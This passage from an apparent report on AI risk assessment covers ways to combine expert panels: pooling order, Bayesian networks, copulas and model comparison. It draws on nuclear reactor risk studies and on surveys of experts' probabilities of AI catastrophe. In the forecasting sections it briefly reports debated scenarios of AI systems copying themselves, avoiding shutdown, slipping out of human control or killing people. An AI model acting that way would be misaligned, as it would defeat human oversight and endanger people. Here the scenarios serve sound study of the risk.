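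When two panels have no members in common, an analyst can only average each panel's estimates first and then multiply the averages. Suppose one panel's two members give 0.9 and 0.1 for the first step, and the other panel's two members give 0.9 and 0.1 for the second. Nobody has answered both questions, so the analyst has no individual products to average. Pairing the high answers together and the low answers together would give an average product of 0.41, while pairing each high answer with a low one would give 0.09. The answers don't show which pairing is better. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.25, which assumes that experts' views of the two steps are unrelated.

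This assumption is doubtful for AI because people who expect rapid progress may, for that reason, give high figures for dangerous capabilities, for attempts to misuse them and for the failure of safeguards.

If several people sat on both panels, the analyst could estimate how closely their answers to the two questions are correlated and assume the same correlation for the other panelists. Four or five people would give only a rough estimate, but using it would probably be better than assuming no correlation.

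A body that can't spare experts for two panels could ask every panel member one extra question, such as how capable AI systems will be in 2030. The analyst would then match members of different panels who expect similar progress. The analyst needs the answers only to sort people by outlook, so they are useful even if some members, such as a specialist in hospital security, may answer poorly.

The effect also depends on the pooling formula. With the geometric mean of odds, multiplying first gives 17% in the two-expert example and averaging first gives 25%, so multiplying first now produces the lower figure instead of the higher one. A body should therefore choose both the formula and the order before it sees any estimates. Otherwise, its staff could pick the combination that gives the answer they prefer.

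### Bayesian networks

Unlike a chain, a Bayesian network can represent a common cause, such as rapid progress that makes both a dangerous capability and attempts at misuse more likely. The network is a diagram in which each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

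In the earlier example, fast and slow progress are equally likely. A dangerous capability has a probability of 90% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, and a serious attempt at misuse has a probability of 35% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. Drawn as a network, this example has three nodes, with arrows from progress to the other two.

The network can revise its probabilities as news arrives, so news from the misuse panel can change the capability panel's figure without another meeting. Suppose investigators discover a serious attempt but don't know what tools the attackers had. Attempts are seven times as likely under fast progress, so the probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the probability that the capability exists rises from 50% to 80%.

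Networks suit a body divided into panels because each panel can fill in the tables for its own variables. They also reduce the number of probabilities the panels must estimate. A complete joint distribution for ten yes-or-no variables requires 1,023 probabilities, but a network in which no node has more than two incoming arrows needs at most 40. The reduction is smaller if many variables influence the same one, since a node with five incoming arrows needs 32 probabilities on its own.

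Errors in the diagram are more dangerous. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct influence on another. If two panels overlook an influence because it crosses the boundary between them, the network will still produce a precise probability, with no sign that anything is missing. Standard networks also can't contain loops, although giving each variable a date gets around this.

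*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using networks to decide when a cyber risk from AI has become intolerable. Most companies' thresholds describe what a model can do. The proposed network would also include attackers' behaviour, the strength of defences and the conditions under which people can use the model. Its final node could have the states low, medium, high and intolerable, each with a probability.

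Their example is AI-assisted phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to obtain money or information. The variables include how easily criminals can get a suitable model, how convincing its messages are, and how well countermeasures work. The node for the increase in phishing volume has four possible states.

Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a small set of data whose size depends on the expert's confidence. For example, an expert might estimate that a type of attack succeeds 20% of the time, and be as confident as someone who had seen two successes in ten attempts. If investigators then record 16 successes in 40 real attempts, the combined rate is 18 in 50, or 36%. The expert's opinion has less influence on the combined rate as more data are collected.

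The proposal leaves some hard problems unsolved. Its data may be biased, because companies that sell protection have a reason to exaggerate threats such as phishing. Someone has to review the diagram regularly, as well as the numbers in it. Even a perfect network could not determine how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal question, not a statistical one. They also suggest checking whether a network would have predicted later incidents from only the data available beforehand. That would be a good test of the parts that cover common attacks, but not of those that cover catastrophes.

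### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most developed application to AI so far comes from Murray and colleagues, who modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the yearly damage without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could complete every task in two cybersecurity tests.

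Murray and colleagues call their models Bayesian networks, but much of the structure is a chain. An attack succeeds only if every step does, and each step's probability is conditional on success in the previous one. All the steps also depend on the AI's test scores, which act as a common cause. This structure works well for calculating the overall chance of success, but Murray and colleagues say it can't answer every question a full network could, such as how success in one step changes the probability of another.

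They turn each expert's answers about a probability into a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that can lean towards either end. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a stretched version called PERT. If its lowest value is a, its most likely value m and its highest b, then:

> Mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

With limits of 10 and 90 attackers and a most likely value of 20, the mean is 30. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from each distribution, calculates the damage and repeats this many times. Each run uses a single expert's values, so Murray and colleagues multiply before averaging. They can do this because the same group estimated every quantity.

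Some attacks can succeed by more than one route. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. But if both routes work against exactly the same careless victims, the chance is only 30%. When successes are positively dependent, assuming independence therefore underestimates the risk from an attack that needs several steps to all succeed, and overestimates the risk from one that needs only one of several routes to work.

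In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The hypothetical AI raised it significantly further. None of the four main factors (the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack) explained the increase in every model. A policy that targets only one factor, such as deterring new attackers, would probably leave much of the added risk in place.

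The evidence behind these results is uneven. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The estimates for the other eight came from simulated experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware model, and the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger using the human estimates than using the simulated ones.

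Expected damage fell with AI in the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' reasoning was that current AI tools might mislead such skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those for attacks without AI. Suppose an attack without AI has a 95% chance of causing $1 million in damage and a 5% chance of causing $100 million, for a mean of about $6 million. An estimator who predicts that AI will raise the damage to $2 million, with a narrow range around that figure, has doubled the most likely value but cut the mean by about two-thirds.

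Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. An integrated estimate also needs the probability of a catastrophe, which their expected losses don't show. An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean losing that amount every year or a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion, and only the second carries a risk of catastrophe. They asked experts about averages, and they say this probably understates the total risk where rare attacks do enormous damage. They recommend modelling such extremes separately.

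### Joining estimates with a copula

Panels may know that two quantities tend to rise together without being able to draw a diagram of the causes. A copula lets each panel keep its own distribution and adds a description of how the quantities vary together, such as how often one is near the top of its range when the other is too.

Suppose one panel thinks there will be either 100 or 1,000 attackers, with equal probability, and another thinks each attack has either a 1% or a 10% chance of success, also with equal probability. Each attacker tries once. If the two quantities are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is about 30, and the probability of the worst combination, with 100 expected successes, is 25%. If instead there is an 80% chance that one quantity is high when the other is, the expected number rises to about 42 and the probability of the worst combination to 40%,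 even though neither panel has changed its estimate.

Murray and colleagues note that more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but their models don't measure this dependence. They considered using copulas but left them out for simplicity.

Experts may find it hard to state a correlation directly. A facilitator can instead ask, "If the number of attackers turns out to be above your middle estimate, what is the probability that the success rate is also above your middle estimate?" An answer of 50% means no dependence, and 80% means strong dependence.

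Answers to such questions provide little information about extremes. The most familiar copula is based on the bell curve. Under this copula, with a correlation of 0.5, if one quantity is in the worst 5% of its range, the other is in its own worst 5% about 24% of the time. For the worst 0.1%, the figure is only about 5%. Other copulas keep the extremes closely linked. Two copulas could therefore fit everything the experts say about ordinary years and still give very different probabilities of a catastrophe.

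Correlation estimates from different pairs of panels can also contradict each other. If capability and investment have a correlation of 0.9, and investment and adoption do too, the correlation between capability and adoption must be at least 0.62. A group that looked only at capability and adoption might estimate 0.3. Someone would have to notice that the three figures are inconsistent and ask the panels to reconsider.

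### Asking ice-sheet experts about dependence

For *Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 specialists for this kind of information about the ice in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The specialists estimated how snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea would change in each region. They also judged how strongly these processes would be correlated, including in extreme cases.

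For 5 °C of warming, the median contribution of the ice sheets to sea-level rise by 2100 was 51 centimetres, and the 95th percentile was 178 centimetres. The 95th percentile for total sea-level rise, which also includes melting glaciers and the expansion of warmer water, was above 2 metres.

Dependence has its greatest effect on the upper end of a total. If the contributions of three ice sheets are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the 95th percentile of the total is about 28 centimetres above the average. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it is about 40 centimetres above. The average is the same in both cases. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* uses the same elicitation to show how including correlations and links between extremes can prevent analysts from underestimating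 the likelihood of extreme values.

The IPCC's 2021 report did not rely on the results for its likely range of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, which was 0.63 to 1.01 metres. It used them, alongside a model of collapsing ice cliffs, for a separate set of low-confidence projections. Based on these projections, it warned governments that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. This was a clear improvement on 2007, when the headline range left out faster ice flow, because policymakers received a figure for the extreme case together with a warning about its quality.

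AI panels would find it harder to do the same. The ice specialists could judge how Greenland and Antarctica would behave together because both questions were within their field. Few people know enough about both criminal groups and the economics of AI to say how changes in one relate to changes in the other. After the panels have finished their own estimates, a body could bring together a few members of each only to answer such questions.

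### Comparing several whole models

Each of these three methods produces a single model, which may be wrong in ways its builders can't see. In the paper on their workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that the field should expect to need several models. One reason is that governments ask different questions. A model for deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold has to give clear results for cases near the threshold, while a model for choosing between safeguards has to represent how each safeguard works.

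The other reason is uncertainty about the right structure. Without the usual assumption of independence, a model with ten parameters requires estimates of up to 45 relationships between them, and each estimate adds uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong argument for models with few parameters. Several small models with different assumptions may therefore be more useful than one large model whose many dependences nobody can estimate well.

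An analyst can reduce the work by testing which relationships between quantities most affect the final probability. If changing the dependence between two quantities from none to very strong raises that probability only from 3% to 3.2%, the panels need not discuss it, but if the probability rises to 9%, they should spend an afternoon on it.

Weather forecasters use Bayesian model averaging to combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. If two models start with equal weight, and one gave a 60% probability to something that then happened while the other gave it 20%, their weights become 75% and 25%. Forecasters can update the weights this way every day, but no one can do so for AI catastrophes, so the weights for the panels would have to come from smaller events or from judgement.

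Comparing models is useful even without weights. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, those answers deserve more confidence, unless the models rely on the same experts or data. If the models disagree, analysts can look for the assumption responsible. This is harder when teams structure their models differently, and the workshop paper suggests that they could share some components, such as a list of the steps in an attack.

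Averaging makes sense only for models of the same harm. Models of different harms each give a lower bound on the total risk. If one model estimates a 2% probability of a catastrophic attack on hospitals and another estimates 3% for power grids, the average is 2.5%, but the probability of at least one such attack is 3% or higher, even without counting attacks on other targets.

Models can also give different estimates of a risk and still support the same decision. Suppose one model puts the probability of a disaster at 2%, falling to 1% with strict access rules and to 1.5% with faster software repairs. Another puts it at 20%, falling to 8% and 14% respectively. The access rules reduce the risk more in both models, so a government that can adopt only one measure knows which to choose. It still doesn't know whether the remaining risk would be 1% or 8%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that deciding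 whether to allow a system at all may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates.

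## How nuclear risk studies combined expert panels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, had to combine the judgements of separate specialists because no single group understands every step of an accident that harms the public. Equipment must break, the fuel must overheat, the building around the reactor must leak and the wind must carry radioactive material towards people. In 1990, long before anyone tried to combine specialists' judgements about AI, the NRC published risk figures for five power plants that drew on seven expert panels. Its study is the closest real test of the claim that separate panels prevent an integrated estimate.

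### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear analysts describe accidents with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a power cut, and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree starts with one of those failures and traces it back to the smaller faults that could cause it. In a fault tree, an AND gate means the failure requires all the faults below it, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

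In an invented example, a plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years on average. Two diesel generators should then take over, but each has a 2% chance of not starting. There is also a 0.1% chance that a flaw they share, such as contaminated fuel, stops both. The fault tree gives the probability of losing all backup power:

> Both fail separately (AND gate): 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004
>
> Both fail separately, or the shared flaw stops them (OR gate): 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014, approximately

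The event tree starts with the loss of the grid and uses this result at its first branch. At the next branch, engineers have a 30% chance of failing to restore power before the fuel overheats:

> 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.3 = 0.000021 a year, or about once in 48,000 years

An analyst who left out the shared flaw would calculate a frequency of about once in 167,000 years. Most of the risk in this example therefore comes from dependence between the generators, although each one is fairly reliable.

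### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, was the first large-scale application of both kinds of tree, according to Jackson and colleagues. It estimated the risk of a core meltdown at two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It concluded that meltdowns were more likely than people had believed but would do considerably less harm outside the plant.

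Some officials had doubted from the start that the method was ready. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one of them, Stephen Hanauer: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The NRC showed no such doubt when it published the results, saying in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

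After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the committee said it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the stated error bounds were far too narrow. It blamed sparse data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common causes of failure, such as the shared flaw in the example above. It also criticized the study's executive summary for giving too favourable an impression of reactor risks.

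A narrow range can mislead even if its centre is right. Suppose the study had put the chance of a meltdown between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, when the evidence supported only a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Both ranges centre on about 1 in 30,000, but the top of the wider one is ten times higher, and that would matter most to a regulator worried about the worst case.

In a policy statement on 18 January 1979, the NRC's commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable (NRC, 1979). They still supported wider use of the method, and their staff could use it to compare accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. After fuel partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania that March, both major investigations recommended that the NRC use probabilistic analysis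 more.

The electricity industry thought the committee had been too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the firm Science Applications, argued that WASH-1400 had most likely overestimated the average risk by a factor of 12. But it also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, which supports the committee's main point. For the Surry plant, WASH-1400 had estimated 46 cases of core damage per million years of operation from failures inside the plant, and the median in the later five-plant study was 23. The two figures are similar, but this only modestly supports the original one, because the later analysts used much the same method.

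### Seven panels and five plants

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150) was partly a response to the criticism of the stated uncertainty. The NRC commissioned separate analyses of the Surry, Peach Bottom, Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion plants. It convened seven panels of three to ten experts from industry, universities, government laboratories and its own staff for quantities that were very uncertain and likely to affect the risk substantially.

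| Panel | An example of what it estimated |
|---|---|
| Accident frequency | How often valves between high-pressure and low-pressure pipes fail |
| Pump seals | How often the seals of the reactor's coolant pumps fail, and how large the leaks are |
| Events inside the reactor vessel | How much hydrogen the overheating fuel produces |
| Loads on the containment building | How much the pressure in the building rises when the vessel breaks |
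| Molten fuel and the containment | Whether molten fuel would melt through the steel shell at Peach Bottom |
| Strength of the containment | The pressure at which the building fails |
| Release of radioactive material | How much escapes from the fuel and how much stays in the vessel |

Many of these questions are conditional. For example, the experts on loads estimated how much the pressure would rise if the vessel broke. The panel on strength estimated the pressure at which the building would fail, so the loads experts did not have to decide whether it would survive.

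A simplified example shows how an analyst could combine the two panels' answers. Suppose the experts on loads think the pressure is equally likely to reach 60, 90 or 120 pounds per square inch, and the experts on strength think the building is equally likely to fail at 80, 110 or 140. The pressure exceeds the strength in three of the nine combinations, so the probability of failure is 33%, a figure neither panel could have supplied alone. The calculation treats the two quantities as independent, which is reasonable here because the strength of the concrete does not depend on how violently the vessel breaks.

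The project staff defined each question and the conditions that other questions imposed on it, but the experts could add or drop questions. The experts practised on almanac questions with known answers, then had one to four months to prepare. During this time, the staff briefed some panels on other panels' results. At a final meeting, each panel discussed its members' methods but not their numbers. Interviewers then questioned nearly all the experts one at a time, and analysts gave each expert's distribution equal weight.

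Because each answer was pooled separately, the pooled distributions could not show whether the experts who expected the most hydrogen would also have expected the weakest building. Apart from the first two panels, whose members the NRC listed together, only one person sat on more than one panel, so there was little evidence about such patterns. The sampling method could include correlations between quantities, but the analysts had to specify them.

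That method was Latin hypercube sampling, a more efficient version of the Monte Carlo simulation described earlier. For 100 runs, an analyst divides each quantity's distribution into 100 slices of equal probability and draws one value from every slice, which guarantees that the most extreme slices are included. The analyst then shuffles each quantity's values and assigns one to each run.

Each run passed through a series of linked models, covering the frequency of accidents, their progress inside the building and the release of radioactive material. Between models, the analysts sorted the many possible accidents into fewer groups. The containment specialists needed to know the pressure in the reactor and whether the containment's water sprays still worked, but not which pump had failed first. Like global temperature in climate assessment, these groups let each team work from a short description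 of the previous team's results.

Finally, the analysts multiplied the frequency of each kind of accident by its consequences and added up the products. They repeated this for every run to get a distribution of risk for each plant, including the expected number of deaths a year.

### How wide the results were

The table gives the NRC figures for the frequency of core damage at Surry, in events per million years of operation. The last column is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th. EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, the research organisation of the American electricity industry.

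| Cause | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures inside the plant, except fires | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 | 19 |
| Of these, valve failures that open a path out of the building | 0.000038 | 0.049 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 140,000 |
| Fires | 0.54 | 8.3 | 11 | 38 | 70 |
| Earthquakes, using Livermore's hazard estimates | 0.39 | 15 | 120 | 440 | 1,100 |
| Earthquakes, using EPRI's hazard estimates | 0.30 | 6.1 | 25 | 100 | 330 |

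The total for failures inside the plant has a much narrower range than the valve failures it includes, because they add so little to the total that even enormous uncertainty about them barely affects it. Valve failures matter more for harm to the public, because the coolant escapes outside the containment building and bypasses its defences. An AI assessment could likewise give a fairly precise probability for all serious incidents even if very little is known about the worst ones.

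The study disproves the simple claim that separate panels cannot contribute to a single risk estimate. Seven groups of specialists, most of whom never worked together, contributed to one risk distribution for each plant. But a central team had built the models and written the questions, so the panels did not have to agree on how their subjects connected. The panels covered only 28 issues, and the project's own analysts or other specialists supplied the remaining inputs. A body whose panels choose their own questions and write their own chapters would not get the same result.

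Even this study was not fully integrated. The analysts had no time in the schedule to analyse uncertainty about consequences outside the plant, apart from changes in the weather. They looked only at reactors running at full power, and considered fires and earthquakes at just two of the five plants. In its comparison of the plants, the NRC advised caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year, because events that nobody had modelled might matter more at that level.

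### Two answers about earthquakes

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and EPRI, working for the industry, had each used expert panels to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains. When the NRC applied both sets of estimates to identical models of the Surry plant, the mean frequency of core damage from earthquakes was almost five times higher with Livermore's estimates than with EPRI's. Earthquakes were three times as large a danger as failures inside the plant under Livermore's estimates, but a smaller danger than those failures under EPRI's.

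The medians differed by a factor of only 2.5. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the upper end of the range, where a few very high estimates can raise the mean without affecting the median much.

To estimate the earthquake hazard at a site, experts have to judge where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance. The Livermore team divided the country into fairly large earthquake zones and allowed for great uncertainty about how quickly shaking weakens, while the EPRI team used much finer zones and allowed for very little uncertainty. When analysts gave both teams' computer programs the same inputs, the results were similar, so the teams' estimates differed mainly because of their inputs.

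One Livermore expert had a particularly large effect on the results. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991* advises against using the parts of Livermore's results that this expert's judgements dominated, and expresses doubt that the mean was realistic. An average depends mostly on the highest estimates, so one expert can easily dominate it.

The treatment of experts accounted for a large share of the disagreement, though this evidence doesn't give an exact figure. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission saw how the teams obtained expert input as a main reason for the discrepancy. The plant models and computer programs can explain little of it, which leaves the choice of experts, the questions they answered and how each team handled outliers.

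### A technical integrator

The NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy then jointly paid for a committee to recommend a better procedure. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published its procedure in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). The committee's chair, Robert Budnitz, had served on the Lewis committee and had been one of the experts on accident frequency in the five-plant study.

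The procedure has four levels of study, each more complex and expensive than the last. At level 1, a technical integrator, who may be one person or a small team, reviews the published evidence and produces a distribution. At level 2, the integrator also contacts scientists who hold competing views. At level 3, the integrator brings those scientists together to present and defend their views. At level 4, experts on a panel produce their own distributions, and a technical facilitator/integrator leads the discussion and combines the distributions.

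The integrator is responsible for the final distribution and must be able to defend all of it. It should represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold after seeing the evidence, not just the average of the participants' views. An integrator faced with the extreme Livermore expert would have asked for the expert's reasoning, put it to the other experts and judged how much support it deserved. The extreme view might still have affected the result, but the integrator would have had to justify that effect.

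In a body with several panels, the integrator's most important job would be to account for how the panels' subjects depend on each other. An expert on hospital security can defend one conditional probability and an economist another, but neither is responsible for the product of the two. The integrator would be, and would have to explain, for example, why wider access to AI systems raises the estimated number of attacks by half rather than fivefold.

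The procedure gives the integrator, whether one person or a team, a great deal of influence. Independent reviewers can challenge the integrator during the work, which helps catch mistakes before publication, but the integrator must still use judgement. The procedure is also expensive, and the National Research Council expected that sponsors would almost certainly use its fullest version only for major critical facilities. It has nevertheless remained in use, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since issued detailed guidance on how to apply it.

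### What made integration possible

A power plant is a bounded system, with a finite number of pumps, valves and pipes. Jackson and colleagues consider this a crucial difference from frontier AI, which has general-purpose abilities and operates in open-ended environments. In their view, nobody can list its possible failures in the same way. AI also changes faster than power plants do. The five-plant study described the plants roughly as they were in March 1988, and the NRC published it 33 months later. At the pace mentioned earlier, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would double four to eight times in those 33 months.

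Nuclear specialists also largely agreed on the order of events. Fuel has to overheat before it can melt through the vessel, so experts who disagreed about the probability of each step could still agree on the sequence. Some AI risks have a similar order, since an attacker usually has to enter a network before damaging it. But there is no agreed sequence for loss of control, and attackers, unlike failing equipment, may change their plans when they meet a strong defence. The five-plant study had no good way to measure the risk of sabotage, which is the part of nuclear risk most like the misuse of AI.

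Having one sponsor helped because the NRC could choose the questions, pay for the analysis and order more work. The first draft of the five-plant study, in 1987, drew 55 sets of comments totaling about 800 pages. The NRC changed the study substantially and then had a second draft reviewed for about a year. The earthquake studies, by contrast, had two sponsors. Each produced a complete answer, and nobody had the job of reconciling them. AI now has two broad international assessments with different scopes and no common set of questions. Joint sponsorship eventually helped the earthquake specialists, and it could also help AI risk assessment.

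The nuclear analysts also had direct access to what they were assessing. They visited the plants, kept in regular contact with staff, and examined operating procedures and maintenance records. They had equipment failure rates from across the American nuclear industry. International AI assessors have no comparable access. Of the four conditions, access is probably the easiest to create for AI, because governments could require it by law but cannot legislate an agreed sequence of events.

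A body could still define narrow AI scenarios and study them one at a time. The NRC did something similar when it limited its study to five plants and warned that the results did not apply to others. An AI body might consider only ransomware attacks on hospitals in ten named countries during 2028, carried out with publicly available AI systems. That scenario has a manageable number of steps, and police, insurers and hospitals could supply data on several of them. Murray and colleagues have shown that a team can build such scenarios with their nine cyberattack models, although the models' estimates are still rough.

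Splitting the problem into separate scenarios is a good answer to the objection that AI is too open-ended to model, but it can hide causes that the scenarios share. At the Surry nuclear plant, a fire in any of three areas could start a leak and disable the pumps meant to replace the lost water. Similarly, the theft of one powerful AI model could make attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids more likely at the same time. The scenarios would therefore need some shared variables, and an integrator to check that every team used them the same way.

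An AI body's list of scenarios would also be incomplete, as the list for reactors was, so the scenarios' combined probability would be only a lower bound on the total risk. The body could follow the NRC and state the level below which readers should distrust its figures.

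## What existing AI risk estimates show about publishing a number

Researchers outside the assessment bodies have been asking experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe since 2016. Their results give a good idea of what a body could expect if it published a number, as the NRC did for reactor accidents.

### Experts and forecasters in one tournament

The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They worked through four stages, partly in teams, and explained their reasoning in writing. The institute gave prizes for good explanations because it wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade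 each other.

Two of the questions were about disasters caused by AI. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. The medians come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Disaster | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
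| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

If a body had consulted only AI experts, its published probability of extinction by 2100 would have been about eight times as high as if it had consulted only superforecasters. For extinction by 2030, it would have been 200 times as high. The choice of group therefore matters at least as much as the choice of pooling formula.

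Teams that doubted the danger argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that there were many possible ways to do it, that an AI system might improve itself until it found new ones, and that it might need to succeed only once.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of this moved neither side much. They find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for their existing beliefs when there is little risk of being embarrassingly proven wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other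 participants were.

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, a method from *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2022) that rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of disaster. The top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five, gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting each other, possibly because they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together. An official body should be wary of giving people extra weight for knowing what their colleagues think.

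### The first forecasts to come due

The institute has since scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

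All four results give some reason to trust the experts, but much less than four independent checks would, because they all depend on the pace of AI progress. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

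Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk, so a body can't yet settle the dispute by checking who forecast the last few years best. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. However, it was not clearly more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current trend, so a body should publish that extrapolation next to its experts' forecasts.

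If superforecasters underestimated AI progress, their risk estimates may be too low by their own reasoning. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1% when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even when assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters gave only half the probability that experts gave without that assumption. Different expectations about the speed of progress explain part of the gap between the groups, but most of it must come from different views about what AI would do after it arrived.

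### What eight weeks of argument changed

In a follow-up study in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Staff at the study's funder and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts, so they were not a random sample of the field. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued and looked for the sources of their disagreement.

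According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not think the discussion had caused their changes. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

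Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The two groups disagreed much less when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a major fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. The same 22 people could therefore appear deeply divided or close to agreement, depending on the time period and harms the question covered.

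The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow a 22.7-percentage-point gap by only 1.2 points. An assessment body should therefore not promise governments that a few more years of evidence will lead its experts to agree.

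Deeper assumptions explained some of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the history of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The break-in at Hugging Face comes close to such a demonstration, so asking the same people again would be cheap and useful.

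### How the wording changes a survey

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It kept the questions nearly identical in the first three rounds, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which makes their results easier to compare. The best-known question asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

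AI Impacts published the results of the latest round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the researchers invited 19,874 people who had published papers at leading AI venues, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The median probability had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

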